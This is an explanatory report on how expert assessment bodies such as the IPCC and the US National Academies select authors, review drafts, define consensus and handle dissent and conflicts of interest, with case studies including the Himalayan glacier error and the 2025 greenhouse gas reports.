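# How expert assessment bodies reach consensus statements, and whether alignment research could support one

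## What expert assessment bodies do and the main kinds

An expert assessment body brings specialists together to judge what existing research shows about a question and publishes their findings for people who have to act on them. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports inform the UN climate negotiations. Other bodies advise the US government, tell doctors which treatments work, or state a scientific profession's position. Much of what they publish consists of consensus statements, which present findings that the members of a panel have agreed to issue together.

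Expert assessment bodies exist because research rarely reaches decision-makers in a form they can use. A health minister deciding whether to pay for a new screening test may face thousands of relevant papers with different methods and conflicting results, and a fair number of them will be poor. The minister can ask an expert, but a second expert may give a different answer, and an outsider has no good way to tell which of them holds the unusual view. The minister would benefit from a single account of what researchers know, how sure they are and where they still disagree, written by people whom the minister's opponents also have to take seriously.

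### What counts as an assessment

Such an exercise is usually called an assessment. In 2007, a committee of the National Academies, a private institution that advises the US government, compared eight assessments of global environmental change. It defined assessments as "collective, deliberative processes" in which experts review and synthesize the scientific knowledge on a subject to inform a decision. Scholes, Schreiner and Snyman-Van der Walt (2017), in *Scientific assessments*, prefer a shorter definition from Walt Reid, who directed a large assessment of the world's ecosystems: "a social process designed to bring the findings of science to bear" on what decision-makers need.

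Neither definition includes original research. IPBES, the biodiversity body that governments set up in 2012 and modelled on the IPCC, tells its experts not to do new primary research, though they may re-analyse existing data and models. The quality of an assessment is therefore limited by the quality of the literature available to its authors.

A literature review by one author comes closer, but the author chooses the question and has only a journal's referees to argue with. Scholes and colleagues note that most researchers learn to write reviews in their training, but few learn to run a "complex assessment", which suits problems that are both technically hard and publicly contentious. Their example is a South African assessment of shale gas, which took more than 200 authors and reviewers and drew its 17 topics from concerns that residents and the wider public had raised.

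In an opinion poll, experts answer individually without deliberating as a group, and the pollster reports the spread of answers. They do not have to read the evidence beforehand or defend their answers to colleagues who disagree. A poll is quick and can reveal disagreement that an agreed text would obscure, but it produces numbers with little explanation.

A few people write an open letter and then collect signatures. Those who disagree don't sign, so readers learn how many people supported the letter but not how many declined. Most open letters also call for some action, whereas the IPCC and IPBES aim for findings that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it.

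The National Academies make a similar distinction between consensus studies, which are reports by an appointed committee on a fixed set of questions, and workshop proceedings. According to the front matter of their 2017 report *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, a consensus study represents the institution's position. Workshop proceedings only record what individual speakers said, and neither the other participants nor the organisers endorse those statements.

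Much of an assessment's value comes from sorting claims by how settled they are. The UN Environment Programme's glossary entry *Environmental assessment* describes the task as separating what is known and widely accepted from what is unknown or in dispute. Scholes and colleagues add a middle category for things that researchers partly know but are still unsure of. They argue that this sorting lets public debate concentrate on the open questions, many of which are about values and are not for scientists to settle.

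An assessment needs more than technical quality to be used. The National Academies committee adopted three tests from the scholarly literature: credibility, legitimacy and salience. An assessment is credible if other experts trust the technical work, legitimate if the people affected believe the process was fair, and salient if the findings answer the users' questions in time and in terms they understand. An assessment can meet one test and fail another, as the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 did. Some 1,500 scientists contributed and the work was of high quality, but according to Scholes and colleagues it was developed largely without the governments it was meant for, and those governments mostly ignored it. The 1985 assessment of the ozone layer was far more successful, and helped prepare the way for the Montreal Protocol two years later.

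According to *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2007 report, an assessment can settle a disputed scientific question only if the available knowledge supports a clear answer and some policy-making body has the issue on its agenda. Where results conflict or the terms are muddled, a panel can still do the more modest work of making rival camps confront each other's claims, clarifying the vocabulary and listing research that would help. That distinction will matter for alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do.

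### Five kinds of body

**The IPCC.** The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC, which held its first session in November 1988. Its members are countries. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and each working group's elected bureau chooses authors from the nominees, adding other experts where it sees fit. Scientists write the reports, but under the IPCC's governing principles, last amended in 2013, a working group's conclusions are not official until the full Panel of governments has accepted them (IPCC, 2013). Scientists and governments therefore share ownership of the reports, most visibly in the Summary for Policymakers, a short text that governments approve line by line.

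**The US National Academies.** Abraham Lincoln signed the congressional charter in 1863, and the National Academies' *Purpose* describes the organisation as a private nonprofit with three academies, for science, engineering and medicine. Federal agencies pay for most of the studies. The president of the National Academy of Sciences appoints committees of roughly 10 to 20 unpaid experts, according to the Academies' own booklets, reprinted in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). Sponsors may suggest members but cannot select them or propose changes to the report. The committee writes the report, but the National Academies regard it as their own product and stand behind it as an institution.

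**Medical consensus conferences.** The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began holding consensus conferences in 1977 to address disputed medical questions. According to NIH's *Consensus Development Program*, the conferences had produced more than 160 statements by the time the agency retired the programme in 2013. Several other countries copied the format. NIH chose the panel, but the statement belonged to the panel and was not NIH policy. NIH stopped because many other organisations were by then reviewing evidence.

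**Guideline panels** have no single founding date. The US Preventive Services Task Force, one of the bodies NIH named as able to take over, dates from 1984, and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence from 1999. A parent organisation, such as a health agency or a society of specialists, appoints the panel and usually publishes the result under its own name. The panels' output is also different, because they recommend a treatment or a test. To do that, members have to weigh benefits against harms and consider what patients would want, and they can't settle those questions from trial data alone.

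**Statements by scientific societies** are the least uniform of the five kinds, and societies began issuing them at different times. Typically a society's board or council asks a small group of members to draft a position and then votes on it. The society owns the text and issues it in the name of all its members, who may number in the tens of thousands and most of whom did not help write it.

### The steps they share

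For all these differences, the work tends to run through the same seven steps.

1. **Fix the question.** Academies staff and the sponsor agree a written "statement of task" before anyone looks for committee members. The IPCC holds a scoping meeting, after which governments decide whether to have a report at all and what its outline, schedule and budget should be. Some questions fail at this point: the National Academies say they will not take on work for which the evidence base is insufficient.
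2. **Choose the people.** Expertise comes first, but both bodies also want a spread of views. The Academies expect members to hold opinions and try to balance them across the committee. They treat a conflict of interest, ordinarily a financial stake that the committee's work could affect, as grounds for exclusion except in rare cases.
3. **Gather and grade the evidence.** Authors collect the published studies and judge how much weight each can bear.
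4. **Deliberate.** A National Academies committee gathers information mostly in public and argues about it in private, so as to keep sponsors and interest groups out of the room.
5. **Word the findings.** The members have to agree how strongly to put each claim. The IPCC asks its authors to use calibrated language, that is, terms with fixed meanings for degrees of certainty.
6. **Send the draft to reviewers.** In its procedures for reports, the IPCC (2013) provides for a review by experts, then another by experts and governments together, and it publishes the comments with the authors' replies. The Academies keep review comments confidential even after the report is out.
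7. **Approve and publish.** Somebody with authority signs off the final text.

The five kinds differ at different points on this list. The IPCC is most unusual at approval, since none of the others has governments negotiate the sentences of the summary. The National Academies are most unusual at review. Under their guidelines, reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, even if they disagree with the findings, and one or two outside arbiters then evaluate the committee's response. The committee cannot release the report or disclose its findings until that process is complete.

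Consensus conferences were unusual in deliberating for only a few days. A panel heard speakers in open session and wrote its statement before the conference ended. Guideline panels differ most in the third step, where many now start from a systematic review (a search for and appraisal of all the studies on a question, using methods fixed in advance) and rate the certainty of the evidence on a formal scale. Scientific societies are at the other extreme in that step because they often rely on assessments that other bodies have already made. The council's vote is the most important part of their process.

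Written procedures are an imperfect guide to how assessment bodies work. *Procedures* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, traces how the Panel's procedures grew from 12 points in 1991 to several dozen pages, largely because the Panel responded to criticism by adding rules. The chapter also warns against reading the rules as a description of what people do, because members also follow unwritten habits that vary between working groups depending on their members' disciplines.

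### Three meanings of "consensus"

All of these bodies say, or imply, that their texts express a consensus. They do not all mean the same thing by it.

The strictest meaning of consensus is unanimity, where everyone responsible for the text agrees to it. The National Academies come close, because their review guidelines allow a report to be released only after all its authors have approved the revised draft. But the booklets in the EPA reprint give each committee member the right to issue a dissenting opinion, so a member can approve a report for release while rejecting something in it.

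Standards organisations define consensus more loosely, as the absence of sustained objection. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, reproduces the definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It requires general agreement, with no important party sustaining its opposition on a substantial issue, and a real attempt to hear all sides and reconcile their arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity", so on this reading delegates who dislike a sentence join the consensus once they stop opposing it.

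IPCC plenary meetings seem to work in roughly this way, although the IPCC's principles do not define consensus and only commit the Panel to using "all best endeavours" to reach it. If the Panel cannot reach consensus on a report, it must explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, made the same point in slides from a 2025 talk, under the heading "consensus may not always be possible" (posted online by ENSSER, a European network of scientists, 2025). In the slides, he also reminds lead authors of a separate duty to record views that are scientifically valid but do not fit the consensus.

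Deciding this way can be slow because a few determined objectors can delay a decision. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Ethiopia in October 2026 failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the next set of IPCC reports should appear. They disagree over whether all three reports will be ready for a UN review of climate action that ends in 2028. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in early December the governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable again, to a meeting in March.

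In its weakest sense, consensus means broad agreement without endorsement of every line. A society's statement usually rests on this kind of consensus, since members who have never read it are unlikely to have endorsed its wording. So do the long chapters of an IPCC report, which governments "accept". By the IPCC's definition, accepting a chapter means recognising it as comprehensive, objective and balanced although nobody has gone through it line by line. A finding that appears only in a chapter is therefore the judgement of that chapter's authors, and governments have not necessarily agreed to its wording.

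## How the IPCC chooses its authors and has drafts reviewed

Writing an IPCC report and reviewing its drafts takes three to four years from the day governments agree to have the report. This section uses the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities, due in March 2027, as its example because it will be the first report of the current cycle.

### From the outline to the author team

Invited experts draft a report's outline at a scoping meeting. Governments agreed on the outline for the Cities report in Sofia in the summer of 2024. According to the IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026), an outline has fixed chapter titles, with bullet points under each that are only indicative. IPCC officials and outside experts wrote this document to brief participants in two workshops, and the IPCC has not endorsed it. The IPCC (2025) announced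 that nearly 100 authors from more than 50 countries were meeting in Mombasa that July to work on the report's first full draft, and that expert review was due to start in October.

The three main reports of the seventh assessment go through the same process on a larger scale, beginning with a scoping meeting of 240 people. The IPCC asks a "focal point" in each country, often the environment ministry or the weather service, to nominate authors. Experts apply to the focal point, which decides whose names to send on. Observer organisations and bureau members can also nominate people. The IPCC (2025) set a deadline of 17 April 2025 for nominations.

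Under the IPCC's procedures, each working group's bureau should aim for author teams with a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and a balance of regions and of men and women. Each team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

On 18 August 2025 the IPCC (2025) announced that it had chosen 664 experts from 3,771 nominees. They come from 111 countries. About 51% are from developing countries or economies in transition (mostly former communist states), and 46% are women. For the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, the IPCC appointed 721 people, of whom 44% came from developing or transition countries and 33% were women.

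Most of the 664 appointees are lead authors, who write particular sections of a chapter. Coordinating lead authors also write sections and are responsible for the whole chapter. Either can recruit contributing authors, who are not among the 664, to supply text, graphs or data for the lead authors to edit or merge. The remaining appointees are review editors, who write none of the chapter and check how its authors deal with comments.

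### Whose knowledge gets in

The announced figures make the teams look more evenly spread than they are. In *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis published by Carbon Brief, Tandon (2025) counted authors by where they work. Half are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% work there, which is still a record. More than 200 work in Europe and about 70 in Africa. The UK has the most of any country, with 59, but 28 of them are citizens of other countries. IPCC scientists told Carbon Brief that experts from the south often find it easier to apply through a northern institution.

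Governments also narrow the pool of candidates before the bureau sees it. In February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew from an IPCC meeting and, according to a report that Tandon cites, ordered federal climate scientists to stop work on the assessment. The US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, listed as retired since April 2025. The US still has 55 authors, probably in part because observer organisations can nominate Americans when their government does not.

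Even when an author team is balanced, the literature it reads may be skewed. The overwhelming majority of IPCC references are in English, and authors can cite a source in another language only if it has an English summary or abstract. In the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), which covers the sixth assessment's volume on physical science, authors said in 20% of responses that their chapter had assessed some non-English literature. The IPCC's preference for peer-reviewed work also makes it harder to include Indigenous knowledge, much of which is passed on orally.

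IPBES, the biodiversity body, has gone further here. It holds workshops with Indigenous peoples from the scoping stage onwards, and an online call for its 2019 global assessment brought in 1,199 extra documents. The IPCC has no formal guidelines of this kind. It held a workshop on the subject in Reading, England, in February 2026, but the workshop's report (IPCC, 2026) carries a notice that the Panel has not endorsed its recommendations. A more practical step was a deal with the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, which gave seventh-assessment authors access to all its journals. IPCC chair Jim Skea expects this to help authors from developing countries in particular (EnviroNews Nigeria, *IPCC, AGU partner to expand access to publications*, 2025), though it can't do much to bring in unpublished knowledge.

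### Drafts and comments

The authors meet four times, for about a week each. After the first meeting they write a rough draft for internal use. The second meeting leads to the first draft that outsiders see, which only experts review. At the third meeting the authors work through the experts' comments and start a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments review these at the same time. The fourth meeting leads to the final draft, which goes to governments for a last round of written comments on the summary.

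Reviewers don't need an invitation. They register by declaring their expertise, subject to screening, and normally have eight weeks to comment. The IPCC's fact sheet on its review process gives the number of comments on the sixth assessment:

| Report | First draft | Second draft | Final government review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
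| Mitigation | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 |
| All | 61,513 | 131,076 | 13,889 | 206,478 |

Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts, either accepting it or explaining why they did not. For the three main reports, this averages more than 250 replies for each of the 721 people appointed. Authors who answered the 2023 survey complained that outdated software for handling comments made the task harder.

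Each chapter normally has two to four review editors. They make sure that authors properly consider substantive comments, and they advise on how to treat contentious points. If significant scientific disagreements remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex to the report describes them. They also submit a written report on the review to the governments.

Lead authors still keep responsibility for the final text, and the IPCC's procedures don't give review editors the power to hold a report back, which the National Academies' review process has. One of a chapter's review editors is also normally a member of the bureau that chose the chapter's authors, so the check is only partly independent.

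### The Himalayan glaciers

The best-known failure of IPCC review occurred in the fourth assessment, published in 2007. The chapter on Asia stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt nearly so fast. The date came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an interview with an Indian glaciologist. The next sentence said the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Those areas seem to come from a 1996 projection for 2350 that covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions.

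One reviewer asked how 100,000 square kilometres of ice could be left in the year the glaciers were supposed to vanish. Another pointed to evidence that some glaciers in the Karakoram range were growing, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors kept the date. It did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, and most readers overlooked it until glaciologists challenged it publicly in late 2009. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010 and admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

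That March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. In its review, published in August 2010, the Council found the process successful overall but recommended that review editors use their authority more fully. It suggested that they identify the most important issues soon after the comments arrived. Authors would then answer those issues in detail, reply briefly to other points of substance and ignore purely editorial remarks.

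The IPCC (2011) responded with decisions taken in Kampala. Governments welcomed new guidance for review editors and raised the limit to four editors per chapter, but they could not agree on whether expert reviewers should be anonymous. Authors still reply to every comment, so the Council's plan to reduce that work has not taken effect.

The IPCC also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and tightened its rules on sources. Each chapter team should now check the quality of every source before using it, and newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Anyone can report a possible error to the secretariat. If the original authors deny the error and an initial review doesn't settle the matter, at least three experts who had no part in the chapter examine it. This procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information available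 at the time. When new research overturns a finding, the text stays unchanged until the next assessment.

These changes might not have caught the mistaken glacier date. The authors in 2007 already had a duty to assess unreviewed sources critically, and reviewers had raised doubts about the date, but nobody made sure that the authors dealt with those doubts. Extra review editors should help with that, but they also have more to do, because the sixth assessment drew more than twice as many comments as the 2007 assessment, which drew about 90,000.

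### Too much to read, and whether AI should help

The literature is growing even faster than the number of comments. It doubles roughly every five to six years, according to the Reading briefing, and the sixth assessment cited some 60,000 references. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the studies cited in the first assessment amounted to 60% of the climate studies in a large index of journals, but that by the sixth the figure was about 15%. The risk of missing something important has presumably grown, though authors may also have become more selective.

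Al Khourdajie, a researcher at Imperial College London, would let IPCC authors use AI tools to find and screen papers and to map what a field has studied, but not to write the synthesis. The IPCC could run such tools itself, or wait for other researchers to publish AI-assisted reviews and assess them like any other paper. The second option fits the IPCC's mandate better. But IPCC authors would need to know enough about the tools to judge the results, and many climate scientists may not.

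*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, focuses more on legitimacy. They argue that an assessment is valuable partly because hundreds of researchers reasoned their way to a shared view and governments then agreed to the summary. A machine could produce an accurate synthesis that lacked this standing. They describe four possible futures: AI agents spread through professional work, people come to trust AI more than human experts, researchers stay cautious, or the public turns against the technology. If trust in AI is high, groups with an agenda could generate "shadow versions" of an IPCC report from the same literature and use them to dispute its findings.

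For the Cities report, the IPCC's scientific leadership allows authors to use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data, provided they document the use and verify the output. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Every chapter team has to declare what AI it used, and support staff check the drafts.

The Reading briefing defends human judgement partly by arguing that AI cannot assess a study's rigour or resolve a real scientific disagreement, and it treats these limits as inherent in how the systems work. These limits are a risky basis for a rule, because the same briefing describes new capabilities emerging monthly, and AI systems have become considerably more capable since February 2026. The argument from legitimacy is stronger because it would still apply if the AI's judgements were correct.

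Buck and colleagues point out that any comprehensive AI policy would need the consensus of the member governments. The IPCC's overdue review of its procedures would be a natural time to adopt one, but in March 2026 the IPCC announced that governments had postponed the review to future sessions. For now, author teams and their support staff make most choices about AI use themselves.

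## How a National Academies committee reaches and tests its findings

A National Academies committee is far smaller than an IPCC author team, and no government approves its text. Most studies take between six months and two years. The committee works in private for much of that time, so readers have to rely on how the Academies choose its members and how outside experts review its draft.

### Agreeing the question

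Once Academies staff and the sponsor have agreed on the statement of task, the executive committee of the governing board must approve it, along with the work plan and the budget. According to the booklets in the EPA reprint, the committee considers whether the question is important and timely, whether researchers know enough to answer it, and whether the Academies are competent to take it on. The committee often changes the proposed task and occasionally turns a study down.

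After that, the sponsor has no control over how the study proceeds, according to the National Academies' 2016 web page *Our Study Process*. The Academies' current principles qualify this a little, because every sponsor has to agree to a substantive change in a project. A sponsor therefore keeps some say over the study's question after work has begun, but not over its findings.

The committee must answer every part of its statement of task and may not go beyond it. Members who find the questions inadequate can petition the executive committee to change them. The executive committee reviews these petitions carefully because a group well balanced for one task may be badly balanced for another.

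### Choosing the committee

Staff ask widely for names and draw up a list of nominees. Officials at several levels review the list before the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional committee. Members serve as individuals and do not represent an employer or interest group. Each fills in a confidential form about their financial ties and the positions they have taken publicly on the subject. The members then discuss these disclosures in a closed session at their first meeting.

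If the members' views lean too far one way, the Academies usually add people who think differently. The public can also object to the choice of members during a formal 20-day comment period, which opens whenever the Academies appoint a provisional committee or add a member (National Academies, *Provide Comments on a Project*).

Little is known about whether procedures like these produce better committees. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture paid the National Academies to study how the government selects the committee that advises on its dietary guidelines. The study found "scanty data" on how to judge a selection process and often had to rely on its authors' own reasoning.

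### What Section 15 requires

Some of these steps are legal requirements. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public and open their records. In early 1997 an appeals court ruled that the Act covered National Academies committees, which threatened their ability to deliberate in private. Congress responded later that year by adding Section 15, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*.

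Section 15 works by restricting the agencies. An agency may not use the advice of an Academies committee unless the following conditions hold:

- No agency or federal officer managed or controlled the committee.
- The Academies published the members' names and short biographies and gave the public a chance to comment, if possible before the appointments.
- The Academies made their "best efforts" to balance the committee, to exclude members with conflicts of interest unless the conflict was unavoidable and disclosed, and to make the report their own independent judgement.
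- Meetings at which outsiders gave evidence were open, and the public could obtain the written material that outsiders submitted.
- The Academies published a brief summary of each closed meeting, the final report and, afterwards, the names of the main outside reviewers.

The openness rules have exceptions for material such as classified information. The balance rule is weaker than it looks, because a committee only has to be balanced "as determined by the Academy". Someone who thinks a committee is unbalanced can complain during the comment period, but the Academies decide whether the complaint has merit. The ban on agency control is much firmer, because an agency that took charge of a committee would lose the right to use that committee's advice.

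### Evidence in public, argument in private

Any meeting attended by someone from outside the committee and the Academies counts as a data-gathering meeting. These meetings are normally open, and the Academies prefer to announce them at least 14 days ahead. The Academies post a summary of each closed meeting within 10 days, listing the attendees, the topics discussed and the material received. The summary leaves out anything about the committee's conclusions or drafts.

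An outsider can find out whom a committee heard and much of what it read, but not how its members reached agreement. Meeting in private keeps sponsors and interest groups out, and it probably makes it easier for members to change their minds. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise between members who disagreed.

Individual members often draft sections, but the whole committee is the author. Staff help with research and writing but may not add their own conclusions. According to the booklets, members should strive for consensus without substantially weakening their analysis, and explaining a disagreement may be more valuable than reaching unanimous conclusions too limited to help anyone. In practice, most committees are unanimous.

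### What the reviewers test

The draft goes to reviewers once every member is satisfied with it. Reviewers receive the full text and the statement of task, and the committee sees their comments without their names.

Besides judging whether the evidence supports the conclusions, reviewers are supposed to check, under the National Academies' current guidelines, that the committee admits gaps in the evidence, says when a recommendation rests mainly on a value judgement, and directs each recommendation at somebody with the power to carry it out. According to an older version of the guidelines in the EPA reprint, the most common fault in drafts is that committees don't adequately document their conclusions and recommendations.

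The committee has to answer the reviewers' comments but does not have to accept them, and a reviewer who still thinks the report is wrong cannot veto it. Volunteers called monitors evaluate the committee's replies and can ask for more changes. When the monitors are satisfied, they recommend approval, and the Academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision.

The reviewers listed at the front of a report examined its argument but did not necessarily accept it. A note in the 2017 report on dietary guidelines explains that its reviewers "were not asked to endorse the conclusions" and did not see the final draft.

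After approval, the Academies allow only minor editorial corrections. They may brief the sponsor up to 24 hours before publication, when the text is already fixed.

### When a member disagrees

The Academies expect a committee to describe its disagreements in the report itself. A member who is still unhappy can write a dissent of up to 5,000 words, which appears as an appendix. The introduction and the table of contents must mention it. A dissent has to stay within the statement of task and may not misrepresent the majority. Reviewers can comment on it, but its author doesn't have to reply in writing.

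In 2001, a committee on fuel economy standards for cars and light trucks split over whether making vehicles smaller and lighter had increased road deaths. Carmakers had done this in the late 1970s and early 1980s, partly to meet the standards. The majority concluded that it had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths on US roads in 1993. Two members, the energy researcher David Greene and the car-industry analyst Maryann Keller, rejected that conclusion in an appendix to *Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards* (2002).

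Greene and Keller agreed that people in the lighter of two colliding cars are worse off. But they argued that much of that danger comes from the difference in weight, so making all vehicles lighter would not necessarily increase total deaths. They also thought the available statistics could not reliably separate the effect of a vehicle's weight from the effects of who was driving it and where.

The majority kept its estimate. When the Senate debated stricter standards in March 2002, opponents quoted the death toll, and the Senate rejected the standards. The dissent doesn't seem to have had much influence on that vote, but careful readers could learn from it which of the committee's findings was contested and why. Later research partly supported the dissent. When government analysts separated a vehicle's weight from its size, they found that weight alone had a much smaller effect.

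### Two greenhouse gas reports in 2025

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for its limits on emissions from vehicles. In the summer of 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal the finding, citing a new Department of Energy report 22 times in support. The National Academies then reviewed the same subject in time for the EPA's public consultation.

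The Energy Department's report began in late March, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright started phoning scientists himself, according to E&E News' *How Chris Wright recruited a team to upend climate science*. The group of five became known as the Climate Working Group. Judith Curry, one of the five, wrote on her blog in *Climate science is baaaack* (2025) that the members chose topics partly to suit their own expertise and that each approved the text line by line, though they were not trying to produce a consensus document. Wright wrote in the foreword that he had no control over their conclusions and had not picked people who always agreed. But all five were well-known critics of mainstream climate assessments, so the range of views was narrow by the standard the Academies set for themselves.

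The Energy Department's timetable comes from CBS News' *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over "secret report" by "known climate contrarians"*, and the Academies' timetable comes from the National Academies' project page (2025).

| | Energy Department | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5, chosen by the energy secretary | 16, appointed by the Academies |
| Paid for by | The department | The Academies' own funds |
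| Start | Late March 2025 | Launched 7 August 2025 |
| Published | 29 July 2025, as a draft finished by 28 May | 17 September 2025, as a final report |
| Public input before publication | None | More than 200 comments |
| Review before publication | Eight department employees | Independent outside experts |

The Academies were the faster of the two, so haste can't explain the difference in quality control. Their committee only had to update the science behind the 2009 finding, and it could draw on large assessments that others had already published. Six weeks is still very short for an Academies study, and a standard 20-day comment period on the committee's members would have taken up about half of that time.

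In the National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), the committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, that the evidence for it had become stronger, and that the evidence of current and future harm was "beyond scientific dispute". The Department of Energy's *Climate* (2025), written by five authors, reached very different conclusions. It found that warming appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed, that aggressive efforts to cut emissions could do more harm than good, and that US policy would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate.

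This contrast comes partly from differences in the questions. The Academies' committee left out studies of future economic costs and did not consider how far adaptation might reduce the harm. It also lacked the information to work out what emissions from new US vehicles would add, as it explained in the introduction to the National Academies report. A reader could accept its conclusion that emissions harm Americans and still believe that US vehicle rules would barely change global temperatures.

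On other points, the two groups contradict each other. The Academies' committee found that no known natural cause could explain the observed changes in climate, while the Energy Department's group attributed some of the warming to natural cycles or the sun. Curry expects rising carbon dioxide and warming to bring a net benefit to US farming. The Academies' committee reported that changes in temperature and rainfall were already hurting crops and livestock, even though better technology had raised total production.

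The committee did not respond directly to the Energy Department's report because the report was still a draft. The department's *Notice of availability* (2025) had invited public comments, and Curry expected a formal external review and then a revised version. More than 85 scientists sent a detailed rebuttal. On 3 September, five weeks after the report was published, Wright disbanded the group that wrote it, according to NPR's *Trump's Energy Department disbands group that sowed doubt about climate change* (2025).

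By then two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued. The Climate Working Group was not an Academies committee, so it had to follow the ordinary rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including holding public meetings and having a balanced membership. Records released in the case showed that it had met in secret at least 18 times, according to TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*. The department at first argued that the group was exempt because it had only exchanged facts and information. By January 2026 the department had conceded liability, according to a brief by the Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2026).

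On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young declared that the group was a federal advisory committee and that the department had broken the law. The ruling was narrower than some of the publicity suggested, and it did not address the science. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Young considered releasing the documents a sufficient remedy for the secrecy, and that he dismissed the EPA from the case because there was no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the Act.

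The released emails reveal more about how the group got its question. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes a political appointee at the department telling the authors that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. According to another message, the EPA would wait for the work and use it in its rule. The Environmental Defense Fund was a party to the case and chose which emails to quote. Still, the emails show that officials who wanted to change a policy set the question in private, for authors one of them had picked. A statement of task and a public list of members would have exposed that arrangement at the start.

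Neither report settled the policy. The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, mainly arguing that the Clean Air Act did not authorize it to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles to address climate change. The Academies' committee had treated that legal question as outside its task.

### Who pays for the questions

The Academies' rules do much more to protect a committee's answers from a sponsor's influence than to protect the choice of questions. In 2001 the White House, which was reviewing its climate policy, asked the National Academies for a climate study. It wanted to know, among other things, whether the IPCC's summaries differed in substance from the reports they summarized. The Academies added questions to the statement of task after discussions with the administration. An agency that requests a study in this way may get an answer it dislikes, but it has still decided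 what a committee of leading scientists will work on.

Sponsors can also influence the Academies' work by choosing not to request a study. This influence is hard to measure because a study that no agency wants to fund produces no report. The Academies prefer work that has a sponsor or other decision-maker able to act on the advice, which keeps reports useful but favours questions that somebody in power already wants answered.

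The risk has grown since January 2025. The Trump administration has cancelled dozens of contracts with the Academies, which have laid off staff and reorganised their divisions. The Academies say in their current principles that their federally funded work will change with federal priorities, "as it has with every administration". They also say they won't remove or revise past reports when the context changes, so a new administration can reduce their future work but can't have earlier findings withdrawn.

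Other funders could replace some of the lost money, though the Academies say they will avoid sponsors whom people may see as advocates for a particular policy. That excludes some of the organisations most likely to pay for work on a contested subject. The Academies paid for the greenhouse gas study from an endowment and a fund of their own, so they could study a question the government had not asked. Critics could therefore complain that the Academies had chosen both the question and the timing, during a political fight. The Academies can't often pay for studies themselves, because their own funds are small compared with what federal agencies have usually paid.

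## Conflicts of interest and industry ties on panels

Money can also reach a panel through its members. Many of the people best qualified to judge a drug or a genetically modified crop have advised its manufacturer, run trials for that company or received research grants from it. An assessment body has to decide which of these ties should keep someone off a panel, which it should only disclose and which it can ignore.

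### What counts as a conflict

*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* quotes a definition from medicine in which a conflict exists when an interest "creates a significant risk of inappropriately influencing" how someone carries out a specific duty. By this definition, a conflict is a feature of a person's situation, so a panel member can have one and still judge the evidence fairly.

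The National Academies use a narrower test. Under their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025), people have a financial conflict if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect their own finances or those of a spouse, partner or dependent child. A current tie to an organisation with such a stake also counts, whether it is a job, a paid consultancy, a board seat or work as an expert witness, even unpaid. Assets worth less than $15,000 don't count, and neither do research grants that the funder awards on merit without restricting the research or its publication. Income has no minimum, so even a small consulting fee is a conflict while the consultancy lasts.

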